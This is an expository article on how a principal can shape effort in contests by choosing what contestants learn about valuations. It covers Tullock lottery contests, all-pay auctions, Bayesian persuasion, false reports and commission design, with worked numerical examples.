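# Optimal information design in contests: how a principal gains by choosing what contestants learn about valuations

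## Contests, valuations and the principal's problem

In game theory, players in a contest spend effort or money to win a prize, and they don't get back what they spend, whether or not they win. Economists model promotions, lobbying, patent races, election campaigns and sport as contests. How hard a player tries depends on its valuation, which is what winning is worth to that player in the same units as the cost of effort, and on its beliefs about what winning is worth to the others. Anyone who controls those beliefs can change how hard the players try without changing the prize or the rules. Economists who study information design in contests examine how to do this and who gains from it.

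Suppose a firm has one senior post to fill and two candidates for it, A and B. The salary and promotion criteria are already fixed, but the firm can still choose what the candidates learn about each other, because it has both personnel files and they do not. Zhang and Zhou (2014), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, give the example of a company that can decide whether to announce the list of candidates and whether to reveal their past experience. In *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests*, Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018) give the same choice to a sales manager who knows each employee's ability. The firm is the principal, the party that chooses what to tell the contestants and has its own payoff from the result. That payoff is usually total effort, the sum of all the contestants' efforts.

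Everybody knows that A's valuation is 1. B's is either 1 or 4. B knows which, and the firm can look it up in B's file, but A has no way of finding out. If the unit is a month of unpaid overtime, a valuation of 4 means that B would work up to four months of it for a certain promotion. B's higher valuation may reflect greater ambition or greater ability. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) notes that dividing a player's whole payoff by its cost per unit of effort does not change how the player behaves. A candidate who finds the work four times easier therefore acts like one who values the promotion four times as much, so information about ability is also information about valuations.

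### Two forms of contest

In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of total effort. This is the simplest version of a model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, and it suits contests in which luck plays a part. Write v₁ and v₂ for the valuations of A and B, and x₁ and x₂ for their efforts. A's payoff is then v₁x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁. A keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens when v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. The same condition for B is v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. Dividing one by the other shows that the efforts stand in the same ratio as the valuations, and substituting back gives the total:

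Total effort in the lottery contest = v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂)

With valuations (1, 1), each candidate puts in effort of 0.25, for a total of 0.5. With (1, 4), A puts in 0.16 and B 0.64, for a total of 0.8.

In an all-pay auction, the highest effort wins with certainty and everyone still pays. No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. Whoever is losing would either drop to zero or go just above the other, and once the loser has dropped to zero the winner would cut back too. So the players have to be unpredictable, and the equilibrium consists of probability distributions over effort. Baye and colleagues set these out in full, crediting the two-player case with unequal valuations to Hillman and Riley. Let v₁ be the lower valuation. A will never spend more than v₁, so B never needs to either. B picks an effort at random between 0 and v₁, every level being equally likely. A does nothing at all with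 probability 1 − v₁/v₂, and otherwise picks at random from the same range. B's effort averages v₁/2 and A's averages v₁²/(2v₂), so that, as Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, writes it:

Total effort in the all-pay auction = v₁/2 + v₁²/(2v₂)

In the all-pay auction with valuations (1, 1), both candidates exert an average effort of 0.5, for a total of 1. With (1, 4), B still averages 0.5, but A exerts no effort three-quarters of the time and averages 0.125, so the total is 0.625. Raising B's valuation from 1 to 4 therefore increases total effort by 60% in the lottery contest but reduces it by 37.5% in the all-pay auction.

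In contests with more than two players, weak players may make no effort. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) solve the lottery contest for any number of players and show that a player stays out when its valuation per unit of effort cost is no higher than equilibrium total effort. Two players with valuations of 4 produce a total effort of 2, so a third player with a valuation of 1 stays out. In an all-pay auction with three different valuations, only the two players with the highest valuations make any effort.

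### Why a stronger rival discourages the weaker player

A works less against the strong B than against the weak B in both contests, with an effort of 0.16 instead of 0.25 in the lottery contest and 0.125 instead of 0.5 in the all-pay auction. Economists call this the discouragement effect. In the lottery contest it comes from the marginal return on A's effort, v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)². While B does very little, a bit more effort from B raises this return, because A can no longer win with almost no effort. Beyond a certain point, more effort from B lowers it, because each unit A adds is a smaller share of the total. For a player with a valuation of 1, that point is a rival's effort of 0.25, and the strong B is far beyond it at 0.64. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, use "suppression" for the effect where more effort by the player who is ahead lowers the return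 on effort for the one behind. They show that it holds in every contest of Tullock's type, whatever the parameters, and that it is most extreme in the limiting case, the all-pay auction, where an effort just below B's is worth nothing.

The two contests differ in how B responds to the extra motivation. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found for Tullock's model that raising the favourite's valuation increases the favourite's effort and reduces the underdog's, while raising the underdog's valuation increases both. In the lottery contest, the rise in B's effort from 0.25 to 0.64 easily outweighs the fall in A's. In the all-pay auction, B's expected effort doesn't rise, so nothing offsets the fall in A's. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, stresses that the stronger player's expected effort stays the same however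 strong that player becomes. B only has to beat A, and A's effort will not go above 1, so the added valuation becomes profit for B.

Going from (1, 1) to (1, 4), though, both raises the total stakes and makes them less equal. Yoon separates these effects for the all-pay auction, and an intermediate step through (2.5, 2.5), which has the same sum as (1, 4), separates them for the lottery contest too. Moving from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) multiplies total effort by 2.5 in both contests, to 1.25 in the lottery contest and 2.5 in the all-pay auction. Making the stakes unequal, by moving on to (1, 4), then cuts total effort by 36% in the lottery contest and by 75% in the all-pay auction.

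Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, argue that the usual story, in which the underdog gives up, the favourite relaxes and total effort falls, has no robust theoretical foundation. Total effort in the lottery contest is half the harmonic mean of the valuations, so valuations of (1.6, 1.6) yield the same total effort, 0.8, as (1, 4). Whether inequality seems to reduce effort therefore depends on which average one holds constant. Drugov and Ryvkin also construct a contest with noisy output in which total effort rises as the players become less alike. Their objection is a good one to the blanket advice to level the playing field, but it doesn't change the calculations for these two contests.

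Kirkegaard considers an all-pay auction with private valuations, where each player knows only the range, starting at zero, from which the other's valuation comes. If two players are evenly matched and one becomes slightly stronger, both work harder on average. This holds however small the uncertainty is, even though the opposite happens when valuations are public. So a principal cannot infer the effect of withholding information from results for public valuations, and has to analyze the game with private valuations instead.

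Field and laboratory evidence supports the theory's prediction that weaker players try less when the contest is uneven, but not its prediction that stronger players do too. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 professional darts matches, using the random element in the draw. The larger the gap in ability, the worse the weaker player threw. The stronger player threw no worse, and if anything a little better. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found a similar pattern in laboratory lottery contests, where people invested less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but no less against a weaker one. In theory, a player with a valuation of 4 invests 1 in a lottery contest against an equal and only 0.64 against a rival with a valuation of 1. Darts scores are an imperfect measure of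 effort because they also reflect nerves, and Brox and Goller suggest choking in close matches as one explanation. The laboratory result does not have that problem. If it carries over to promotions, telling a strong candidate that the competition is weak reduces their effort less than the formulas imply.

### Signals, beliefs and the concave closure

The firm can choose how much to tell A about B's valuation. Let p be the probability A assigns to B's valuation being 1. Suppose that A's prior, the value of p before any announcement, is one half. A signal is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each message for each true set of valuations. Full disclosure and saying nothing are both signals, and there are many in between. For example, the firm might always announce "strong" when B's valuation is 4, and when it is 1 announce "strong" a third of the time and "weak" otherwise.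 The value of p after A hears the message is called the posterior, which is 1 after "weak" and one quarter after "strong".

The firm has to adopt the rule before it opens B's file and then stick to it, an assumption called commitment. Without commitment, the firm would read the file and send whichever message got more overtime out of the candidates, and A would discount the message accordingly. The assumption is strong, but not unreasonable for a firm. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, the paper on which most of this literature builds, note that firms already commit to the information they will seek for performance reviews, through contracts or reputation. They also show that a principal without commitment can never do better than one with it, so the results at least give an upper limit on what a principal without commitment can achieve.

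Because A knows the rule and reasons correctly, the firm can spread A's beliefs out but cannot shift them on average. In the example, A hears "strong" with probability 2/3 and "weak" with probability 1/3, so the average posterior is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, which equals the prior. A distribution of posteriors whose average equals the prior is called Bayes-plausible. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction, since any Bayes-plausible distribution can be produced by some signal. The principal can therefore choose the distribution of posteriors directly, without considering how messages are worded.

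The problem can then be drawn as a graph, with p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and on the vertical axis the principal's expected payoff when A holds the belief p and the candidates play the resulting contest. If the firm discloses nothing, its expected payoff is the height of this curve at the prior. If it uses a signal with two possible posteriors, its expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the corresponding two points on the curve. The best such signal is the one whose line is highest at the prior. The most that any public signal can achieve is the height at the prior of the curve's concave closure, which is the lowest concave function lying on or above the curve and has the shape of a string stretched tightly over it. If the curve is concave, the closure coincides with it and the firm should disclose nothing. If the curve is convex, the closure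 is the straight line between its endpoints and the firm should disclose everything.

The two forms of contest turn out to have curves of opposite shape in the promotion example. For the lottery contest, the equilibrium that Zhang and Zhou derive for a player who is unsure of its rival's valuation gives a total effort of 2(1 + p)(2 − p)/(5 + 3p), and this curve bulges. For the all-pay auction one can solve the game directly. B works somewhere between 0 and p if B's valuation is 1, and somewhere between p and 1 if it is 4, so B's effort averages one half whatever p is. A's averages (1 + 3p²)/8. The total is (5 + 3p²)/8, and this curve sags. At a prior of one half:

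| What the firm does | Total effort, lottery contest | Total effort, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.692 | 0.719 |
| Uses the "strong"/"weak" rule above | 0.674 | 0.766 |
| Discloses B's valuation | 0.650 | 0.813 |

With the same candidates and file, the firm should conceal B's valuation if promotion works like a lottery and publish it if the hardest worker is certain to be promoted.

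A partly informative signal is not optimal in either example, because each curve bends in only one direction. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate the remaining possibility with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge's prior is that 30% of defendants are guilty. With no investigation she always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then puts the judge's belief in guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts, and this happens in 60% of cases. On the graph, the curve is a step, at 0 below one half and at 1 from there on. The string runs straight from the left-hand corner to the top edge of the step, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit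 Aumann and Maschler, who used very similar methods to study repeated games and called the construction concavification.

A contest has several listeners, while the courtroom has only one. The method still works as long as every message is public, because everyone then revises the same prior in the same way. If the firm privately tells candidates different things, a single distribution of posteriors no longer describes their beliefs, and the graph is of no use. The graph is also harder to draw when B could have three or more valuations, because the curve becomes a surface.

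### What the principal may want

The vertical axis has measured total effort so far, but the method works for any payoff. *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) lists maximising and minimising total effort as the most common objectives in the literature. A firm wants its employees to work overtime, while a government that regards lobbying as waste wants as little of it as possible. For that government, a disclosure policy that maximises effort is the worst choice.

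Other principals care about who supplies the effort. Brox and Goller contrast the organiser of an innovation tournament, who needs one excellent entry, with the head of a sales team, who needs everyone to sell. The organiser's natural objective is the winner's effort. A principal may also favour one side. In the contest that Díaz-García and colleagues study, the principal has several contestants competing against outside opponents and cares only about its side's share of total effort, which in a lottery contest is its chance of winning. It tries to raise this share by assigning stakes to its contestants, rather than by giving them information about existing stakes. Finally, a principal may care about the contestants' welfare. Kuang and colleagues measure this by the contestants' surplus, which is the winner's valuation of the prize minus everyone's effort. Total effort and contestants' surplus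 together cannot exceed the highest valuation, and they fall short whenever the prize goes to the player who values it less.

With known valuations, these objectives come out as follows.

| Objective | Lottery (1, 1) | Lottery (1, 4) | All-pay (1, 1) | All-pay (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Winner's expected effort | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| B's chance of winning | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
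| Contestants' surplus | 0.50 | 2.60 | 0 | 3.00 |

In the all-pay auction, a stronger B hurts a principal who wants effort and helps one who wants B to win. Interests also conflict over disclosure, because the policy that raises effort for the firm can lower the candidates' combined surplus. In the promotion example with a prior of one half, publishing B's valuation in the all-pay auction raises total effort from 0.72 to 0.81 but lowers the candidates' combined expected surplus from 1.69 to 1.50. In the lottery contest, withholding B's valuation raises total effort but lowers that surplus from 1.55 to 1.46.

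## What it can mean to reveal a valuation

In the promotion example, the firm published or withheld a true fact about B, following a rule it had adopted in advance. Papers on contests also use "revealing" or "reporting" valuations for quite different acts, such as telling a contestant a falsehood or offering a new reward. The principal faces different limits in each case, so a result about one may not hold for another.

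| What the principal does | In the promotion example | What limits the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to a truthful signal | The firm fixes a rule for announcing B's valuation before it opens the file | Bayes-plausibility: A's beliefs must average out to the prior |
| Sends a false report | The firm tells A that B's valuation is 1 when it is 4 | Credulity: A has to believe it |
| Assigns a stake | The firm offers A a bonus for winning, and pays it | The firm's budget |
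| Discloses verifiable facts without commitment | The firm reads the file and then decides whether to show it to A | The incentive to stay silent, which A takes into account |

### Committing to a truthful signal

A committed signal is truthful because the firm follows its rule, even if the labels would mislead someone who didn't know the rule. Under the "strong"/"weak" rule, the firm sometimes labels a weak B "strong", but A knows the rule and allows for this. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender's choice of signal gives the messages their meaning.

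The principal does not have to learn the valuation. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, a survey of the field, compare the principal to a doctor who chooses how accurate a diagnostic test will be without knowing what the patient has. A firm could do the same by hiring an outside assessor and passing on the grade unread. Zhang and Zhou think that commitment is realistic in contests, partly because the law sometimes imposes it, as when US election candidates have to reveal their donors. They also argue that organisers who run the same contest repeatedly have a reputation to protect, though this argument is weaker for a promotion that comes up once in ten years.

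### A false report that A believes

Suppose the firm tells A "B's valuation is 1" regardless of what is in the file, and A believes it. Promotion again works like a lottery contest, the prior is one half, and B knows what A believes.

If B expects A to spend x₁, B's best reply is to spend √(v₂x₁) − x₁, where v₂ is B's true valuation. Adding A's effort gives a total of √(v₂x₁). *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022) restates Zhang and Zhou's contest in essentially this form. Total effort depends on B's true valuation and on A's effort, which in turn depends on what A believes about B's valuation.

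With no disclosure, A chooses a single effort level, 0.213, against both a weak B and a strong one. With the false report, A always exerts effort of 0.25, the right amount against a rival with a valuation of 1.

| Policy | A's effort | B's effort if its valuation is 1 | B's effort if its valuation is 4 | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm discloses B's valuation | 0.25 or 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.650 |
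| The firm says nothing | 0.213 | 0.249 | 0.710 | 0.692 |
| The firm always tells A "1", and A believes it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

No other false report about B would produce more total effort, because total effort rises with A's effort and A would exert at most 0.25 under any belief about B's valuation.

No signal can produce this result, however. After the false report, A is always certain that B's valuation is 1, so the average posterior is 1, while the prior is one half. The policy is therefore not Bayes-plausible. If A finds out that the firm says "1" regardless of the file, A keeps the prior, and total effort returns to 0.692.

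The firm gains the difference, 0.058 or about 8%, from A's credulity. The gain should be measured from 0.692 because saying nothing is the best committed signal in this example. Measuring from 0.65 would wrongly attribute to credulity what the firm could have gained by saying nothing.

The false report lowers both candidates' expected payoffs. A's falls from 0.133 to 0.125, and B's falls from 1.328 to 1.25, a loss nearly ten times as large. Although the firm did not lie to B, B loses because A works harder.

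The 0.75 also depends on B knowing what A believes. If B assumes that the firm has told A the truth, a strong B spends 0.64 instead of 0.75, and expected total effort is only 0.695. Almost all of the gain over silence therefore comes from B's response to A's mistake. In *On Information Design in Games*, Mathevet, Perego and Taneva analyse more generally how information changes behaviour through players' beliefs about the facts and about one another's beliefs.

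Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, describe listeners as credulous when they don't work out what a message means given the sender's incentives, and may take it literally. If every listener is rational and messages don't directly affect payoffs, attempts to deceive are self-defeating, as they are here once A knows the policy. But a sender can gain even if only some listeners are credulous. In their model, the sender exaggerates by a predictable amount. Sophisticated listeners correct for this and recover the truth, while credulous ones overshoot. If the sender cares about the population's average response, it can get exactly the average it wants.

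That argument works only if the quantity has no upper limit, so that a bigger exaggeration is always possible, and if the report varies with the truth. If the firm always quoted a quarter of B's valuation, A could multiply by four to recover it, but if the firm always says "1", A learns nothing about B's valuation from the report.

Definitions of lying and deception vary. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false under the accepted meaning of its words, however the listener interprets it. "B's valuation is 1" is therefore a lie whenever B's valuation is 4, even if A ignores it and so isn't deceived. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than another available message would have. This can happen even when the listener reasons correctly and knows the speaker's strategy.

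Kartik and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for creating false beliefs and exploiting them, not for merely taking advantage of an imprecise belief. The narrower usage suits contests better, because otherwise a firm that publicly adopts a policy of silence might count as deceiving A, even though A knows the correct odds and can choose its effort accordingly.

### Showing the file or staying silent

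A firm that has made no commitment may still have evidence. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) covers this case and the others in one model. The sender announces a rule for its messages, learns the truth, and can then privately revise its choice. The message comes from the original rule with a fixed probability, which measures how committed the sender is. Separately, the information may be verifiable, meaning the sender can withhold but not falsify it, or unverifiable, meaning the sender can say anything.

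Without commitment, the model reduces to cheap talk if the information is unverifiable and to a disclosure game if it is verifiable. With full commitment and unverifiable information, it becomes Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Fréchette and colleagues show that more commitment makes communication more informative when the sender could otherwise lie, and less informative when the sender could only withhold information. With full commitment, it makes no difference whether the information is verifiable.

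In the promotion example, being able to prove what the file shows can hurt the firm. Without evidence, the firm would like A to believe "1" whatever the file shows, so A ignores what the firm says and total effort is 0.692. If A knows that the firm could show the file, the firm gains by showing it when B is weak. A therefore takes silence as proof that B is strong, and expected effort drops to 0.65, the same as under full disclosure. The firm would do better if it could commit to never showing anyone the file.

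### Is a bonus a false report?

The policies so far don't change the candidates' actual stakes. Now suppose a manager announces that A will get a bonus, worth 1 to A, for winning the promotion. A's valuation was originally 1, but A now acts like someone with a valuation of 2. If B knows about the bonus, A's effort rises to 0.444 and expected total effort rises from 0.692 to 1.00. To anyone who sees only the candidates' effort, it looks as if the manager has successfully misreported A's valuation.

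But if the manager pays, there was no misreport, because the payment made winning worth 2 to A. A could know the manager's whole plan, including that its purpose was to get more overtime out of both candidates, and would still work just as hard. The false report about B worked only as long as A did not know the policy.

The manager has to pay a bonus but doesn't need the candidates to be credulous. A wins half the time, so the bonus costs 0.5 on average, and it raises effort by 0.308. The firm therefore gains only if it values a month of overtime at more than about 1.6 times what the month costs a candidate.

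A manager who never intends to pay can get the same total effort of 1.00 if A believes the promise. A expects a payoff of 0.556 but gets 0.056, less than the 0.133 A would have had without the announcement. This is again a false report, but about A's own valuation.

The case is harder to classify in two variations. In the first, the manager sincerely promises the bonus, but the firm then goes bankrupt. By Sobel's definition the manager did not lie, since the manager believed the statement, but A has received no stake and is no better off than if the manager had cheated. In the second, the bonus was already part of the firm's pay policy and A had overlooked it, so the manager who points it out discloses an existing stake rather than creating a new one. Classifying an announcement therefore requires knowing whether the reward existed beforehand and whether the winner actually gets it, which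 the size of the change in effort does not show.

Díaz-García and colleagues model assigned valuations, although they describe the principal as designing contestants' "reported valuations" and, in their conclusion, as "misreporting" them. In their equations, the principal divides its own profit among the contestants, and the payments must add up to exactly that profit. The contestants therefore compete for money they will really receive, so the results do not show what a principal could achieve by lying.

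The limits on signals also don't apply to bonuses. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out payments to the listener and any other change to the listener's payoffs. Bergemann and Morris likewise define information design as the problem of a designer who controls what players know but not the outcomes. In the promotion example, the concave closure gives 0.692 as the highest total effort a public signal can achieve. The bonus raises total effort to 1.00 because it changes the game the candidates are playing.

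### Whose valuation, and who learns it

So far, B has known its own valuation and only A has been uncertain of it, but B may be uncertain too. A candidate who has never managed anyone may not know how much the senior post would suit them, while the firm may have a better idea from its test results and past appointments.

If neither candidate knows B's valuation, B acts on the average of 1 and 4, which is 2.5, and total effort in the lottery contest is 0.714. If the firm tells B alone, and A knows this, expected effort falls to 0.692. If it tells both, expected effort falls to 0.65. If it tells A alone, effort stays at 0.714, because B's valuation matters to A only through its effect on how hard B works, and B cannot act on a valuation B does not know.

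News about the prize itself is different again, because it changes both candidates' stakes at once. Suppose the post is worth the same to both, either 1 or 4 with equal odds, depending on the budget that comes with it. If the firm tells both candidates the value, total effort is 0.5 or 2, for an average of 1.25. If it tells neither, both act on an expected value of 2.5, and total effort is again 1.25. If it tells only one, and the other knows that the first has been told, average total effort is 1.125. In this example, a public announcement doesn't change expected effort, but a private one reduces it.

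Papers with similar titles can therefore be about different problems. In Zhang and Zhou's model, the principal tells A about B's valuation, which B already knows. Kuang and colleagues study all-pay auctions in which players may have limited information about their own valuations as well as their rivals', and the principal sends a public message. The valuations can be correlated, so learning one also gives information about the other. Chen (2019), also titled *Information Disclosure in Contests*, assumes that each player in an all-pay auction has a private valuation, independent of the other's, and lets the principal tell each player about its opponent, publicly or privately. If the principal does this privately, each player also has to guess what the opponent has heard.

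## Assigning valuations to one's own contestants

The bonus in the promotion example raised effort because the firm paid it. Díaz-García and colleagues ask how a principal should assign valuations to several contestants of its own who have different costs and compete against outsiders. Suppose that two sales agents from one firm and an independent rival compete for the same client in a lottery contest. The client is worth 1 to the firm. The firm cannot order its agents to work harder, but it can promise each a commission for landing the client, and the commissions may differ. It wants to maximize the chance that one of its agents succeeds, which equals the two agents' share of total effort. An agent earns nothing if the other lands the client, so the two agents also compete with each other.

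### Who competes and who stays out

Let player i have valuation vᵢ, cost per unit of effort cᵢ and effort xᵢ, and let X be total effort. The player's payoff is vᵢxᵢ/X − cᵢxᵢ. As with two players, each adds effort until one more unit brings in what it costs, so vᵢ(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ. This gives the player's share of total effort:

xᵢ/X = 1 − (cᵢ/vᵢ)X

The ratio cᵢ/vᵢ is the player's relative cost. If the right-hand side is zero or negative, the player does best by making no effort. The shares of the m players who do compete must add up to 1, and so

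X = (m − 1)/(sum of the active players' relative costs)

The two players with the lowest relative costs are always active. Going up the ranking, each further player is active if its relative cost is below 1/X for the group of players ranked before it. With three players, the one with the highest relative cost stays out if that cost is at least the sum of the other two. For example, relative costs of 3, 9 and 10 give a total effort of 2/22, or 0.091, and shares of 73%, 18% and 9%. If the 10 rose to 12, that player would drop out.

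A player's expected payoff, net of effort, is vᵢ times the square of its share. The payoff formula in Díaz-García and colleagues' lemma gives vᵢ times the share, which is the player's expected winnings before subtracting effort.

Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More Than Two Contestants*, had already solved the lottery contest for any number of unequal players. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) covers the wider family in which a player's chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power. If the power is below 1, nobody stays out, because the marginal return to effort is unlimited at zero effort. A principal can therefore drive an outsider out of a lottery contest, where the power is 1, but not out of a contest where the power is even slightly lower.

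### The best commissions

Call the outsider player 1 and the agents players 2 and 3. Write sᵢ for a player's share of total effort and V for what the client is worth to the firm. The firm pays out all of its expected profit in commissions, so v₂s₂ + v₃s₃ = V(s₂ + s₃). By the share formula, an agent supplies a share sᵢ only if its commission is cᵢX/(1 − sᵢ). While the outsider competes, the same formula puts the agents' combined share at (c₁/v₁)X. Substituting these into the budget and cancelling X leaves

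c₂s₂/(1 − s₂) + c₃s₃/(1 − s₃) = Vc₁/v₁

The firm cannot change the right-hand side, so it maximizes s₂ + s₃ subject to this equation. Raising sᵢ uses up the fixed amount at a rate of cᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)², and at the optimum this rate is the same for both agents. Then 1 − sᵢ is proportional to √cᵢ, and so is the commission, so an agent whose effort costs four times as much should get twice the commission.

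Díaz-García and colleagues prove this for any number of subordinates and outsiders. The argument above still applies, because a firm that wants a given share for its side must still get it at the lowest cost. But the rule covers only the agents who compete, and the firm may do best to leave out its costliest agents.

For two agents and one outsider, the best commissions and the resulting chance of landing the client are

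vᵢ = √cᵢ × [2Vc₁/v₁ + (√c₂ − √c₃)²] / [(c₁/v₁)(√c₂ + √c₃)]

Chance of success = [2Vc₁/v₁ + (√c₂ − √c₃)²] / [Vc₁/v₁ + c₂ + c₃]

Once Vc₁/v₁ reaches 2√(c₂c₃), the chance is 1 and the firm can keep the outsider out entirely. With equal commissions it could do so only once Vc₁/v₁ reached c₂ + c₃, which is higher unless the agents' costs are the same. (The end of the published proof gives the square of the first threshold as 2c₂c₃ instead of the 4c₂c₃ that follows from the derivation, but the theorem has the right value.) The theorem omits a condition for low Vc₁/v₁. If Vc₁/v₁ is below √(c₂c₃) minus the cheaper agent's unit cost, the costlier agent drops out, the formulas no longer apply, and the firm should rely on the cheaper agent alone.

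In Díaz-García and colleagues' numerical example, the firm and the outsider each value the client at 1. The outsider's unit cost is 9, and the two agents' unit costs are 10 and 3. The firm could exclude the outsider only if the outsider's unit cost reached 10.95, so both agents and the outsider compete.

| Commissions for the costlier and the cheaper agent | Firm's chance of landing the client | Agents' effort cost | Agents' joint net surplus |
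|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.818 | 0.281 | 0.537 |
| 1.439 and 0.788 (the optimum) | 0.911 | 0.487 | 0.424 |
| None and 1 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.563 |

The agent who is worse at the job gets the higher commission because its effort responds more to extra pay. With equal commissions, the cheaper agent already supplies 73% of total effort, so it takes a large rise in commission to get a little more out of it. The costlier agent supplies only 9% and responds much more. In the budget equation, a small increase in the cheaper agent's share costs 3/(1 − 0.727)², or about 40 per unit, compared with 10/(1 − 0.091)², or about 12, for the costlier agent. Moving money towards the costlier agent brings both costs to about 20. The cheaper agent's share then falls to 61%, the costlier agent's rises to 30%, and the outsider's halves from 18% to 9%.

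The firm can also use the figure of 20 to decide whom else to hire. A third agent would be worth including at a unit cost of 15 but not at 40. Including the agent at 15 and resetting all commissions would raise the firm's chance to 0.923.

For larger teams, Díaz-García and colleagues reduce the calculation to two unknowns, total effort X and the constant β in vᵢ = β√cᵢ. Their reduced problem mistakenly omits X from the outsider's share, using 1 − c₁/v₁ where the full problem has 1 − (c₁/v₁)X, or zero if that is negative. In the numerical case this is 1 − 9, so the outsider's share becomes zero. The reduced problem then yields commissions of 1.413 and 0.774 and a success probability of 1, but the firm's true chance with those commissions is 0.902. Restoring X gives the correct 0.911.

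### The cost of the extra effort

The optimal commissions raise the firm's chance by 0.093 and the agents' effort cost by 0.206. Because the agents receive the whole profit, their combined net surplus falls from 0.537 under equal commissions to 0.424. The costlier agent's surplus rises from 0.008 to 0.127, but the cheaper agent's falls by almost twice as much, from 0.529 to 0.298.

So the design is a good one only if the objective leaves out the cost of effort. A principal that counted this cost would give the costlier agent no commission. The firm would then land the client only 75% of the time, but its side's net surplus would be 0.563, the highest for any pair of commissions that meets the budget.

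The waste is even clearer when the firm can keep the outsider out of the contest. If the outsider's unit cost is 12, commissions of 1.413 and 0.774 do this, and the firm is certain to win the client. Its two agents still spend effort worth half the client's value, competing only against each other. They cannot agree to reduce their effort, because the outsider would then re-enter.

### A budget that balances only in equilibrium

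The firm has to pay the commissions, so its budget limits them. If the agents believed whatever the firm told them about the prize, the firm could tell both that it was enormous and drive the outsider away at no cost. The budget requires the commissions to average to the client's true value. This condition is a little like Bayes-plausibility, but the weights are shares of effort rather than probabilities of messages.

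Díaz-García and colleagues state the budget condition as a requirement that payments equal profit for every possible combination of efforts, which is impossible with unequal commissions. If the costlier agent were the only one working, the firm would owe it 1.439 for every client worth 1. Their optimization imposes the condition only at the equilibrium efforts, where gains on one agent cancel losses on the other on average. If the costlier agent worked 50% harder than in equilibrium, the firm would pay out about 1.06 per client won. A large firm with many clients could absorb this, but a principal with nothing to distribute except the prize could not pay what it had promised.

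Some rules balance the budget whatever the agents do. For example, the firm could split the full profit between the agents in proportion to their efforts, counting each unit of the costlier agent's effort 3.37 times. With the same costs, this contest gives the firm a chance of 0.989, above the supposed maximum of 0.911, and a joint net surplus of 0.489 instead of 0.424. The weighting makes the agents evenly matched, and because the profit to be split is fixed, one agent's gain is the other's loss. The square-root rule is therefore optimal among individual commissions, but it is not the best way to share a profit. Using commissions keeps the mathematics simple because each agent's payoff stays in the standard lottery form.

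The solution also assumes that the outsider knows the commissions. If the outsider wrongly believes that both are 1, and the agents know this, the optimal commissions give the firm a chance of only 0.846. This is because more than two-thirds of the gain comes from the outsider cutting its effort, which it does only if it expects tougher opposition. However, the firm does not have to publish the commissions. For any level of outside effort, it wants its side's share to be as high as the budget permits, so at the outsider's equilibrium effort it chooses the same commissions, 1.439 and 0.788. An outsider who can work out the firm's interests will therefore expect these commissions.

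The assumption that the firm knows its agents' costs is more questionable. Because the firm pays a higher commission to an agent with higher costs, each agent has a reason to appear inefficient. If the lower-cost agent could pass for one with a unit cost of 10, the firm would set both commissions at 1, and that agent would keep 0.529 instead of 0.298.

### Sharing rules within groups

Much earlier, Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, analysed how interest groups divide a prize when their members choose how much to contribute and may free-ride on the others. In the rules he considered, a group divides part of the prize equally among its members and the rest in proportion to their efforts. Commissions of 1 and 1 are the special case in which the whole prize is divided in proportion to effort.

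If the firm instead divided its profit equally regardless of who did the work, the higher-cost agent would do nothing and the lower-cost one would work for half the prize. The firm's chance of winning would fall to 0.60 and the joint surplus to 0.48. Dividing only a quarter of the profit equally gives a chance of 0.724 and a surplus of 0.549, compared with a surplus of 0.537 from rewarding effort alone. The surplus is higher because the higher-cost agent again stops working while the lower-cost one keeps most of its incentive. Nitzan and Ueda (2010), in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, point out more generally that maximizing a group's chance of winning differs from maximizing its welfare, since rewards for relative effort can make members work too hard. Among groups of equal size in their model, the one less likely to win relies more on such rewards to make up for its disadvantage.

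They also doubt that outsiders can observe a group's sharing rule, because the group can change it in secret. *Selective Incentives and Intra-Group Heterogeneity in Collective Contests* (Nitzan and Ueda, 2016) finds that a group whose members value the prize differently needs a different rule for each member to get the best contributions, whereas real incentive schemes normally apply to everyone alike. The paper studies the sharing of costs rather than prizes, but the objection also applies to commissions. A sales force might not accept a scheme that pays an agent who finds the work harder 83% more than another agent for the same result.

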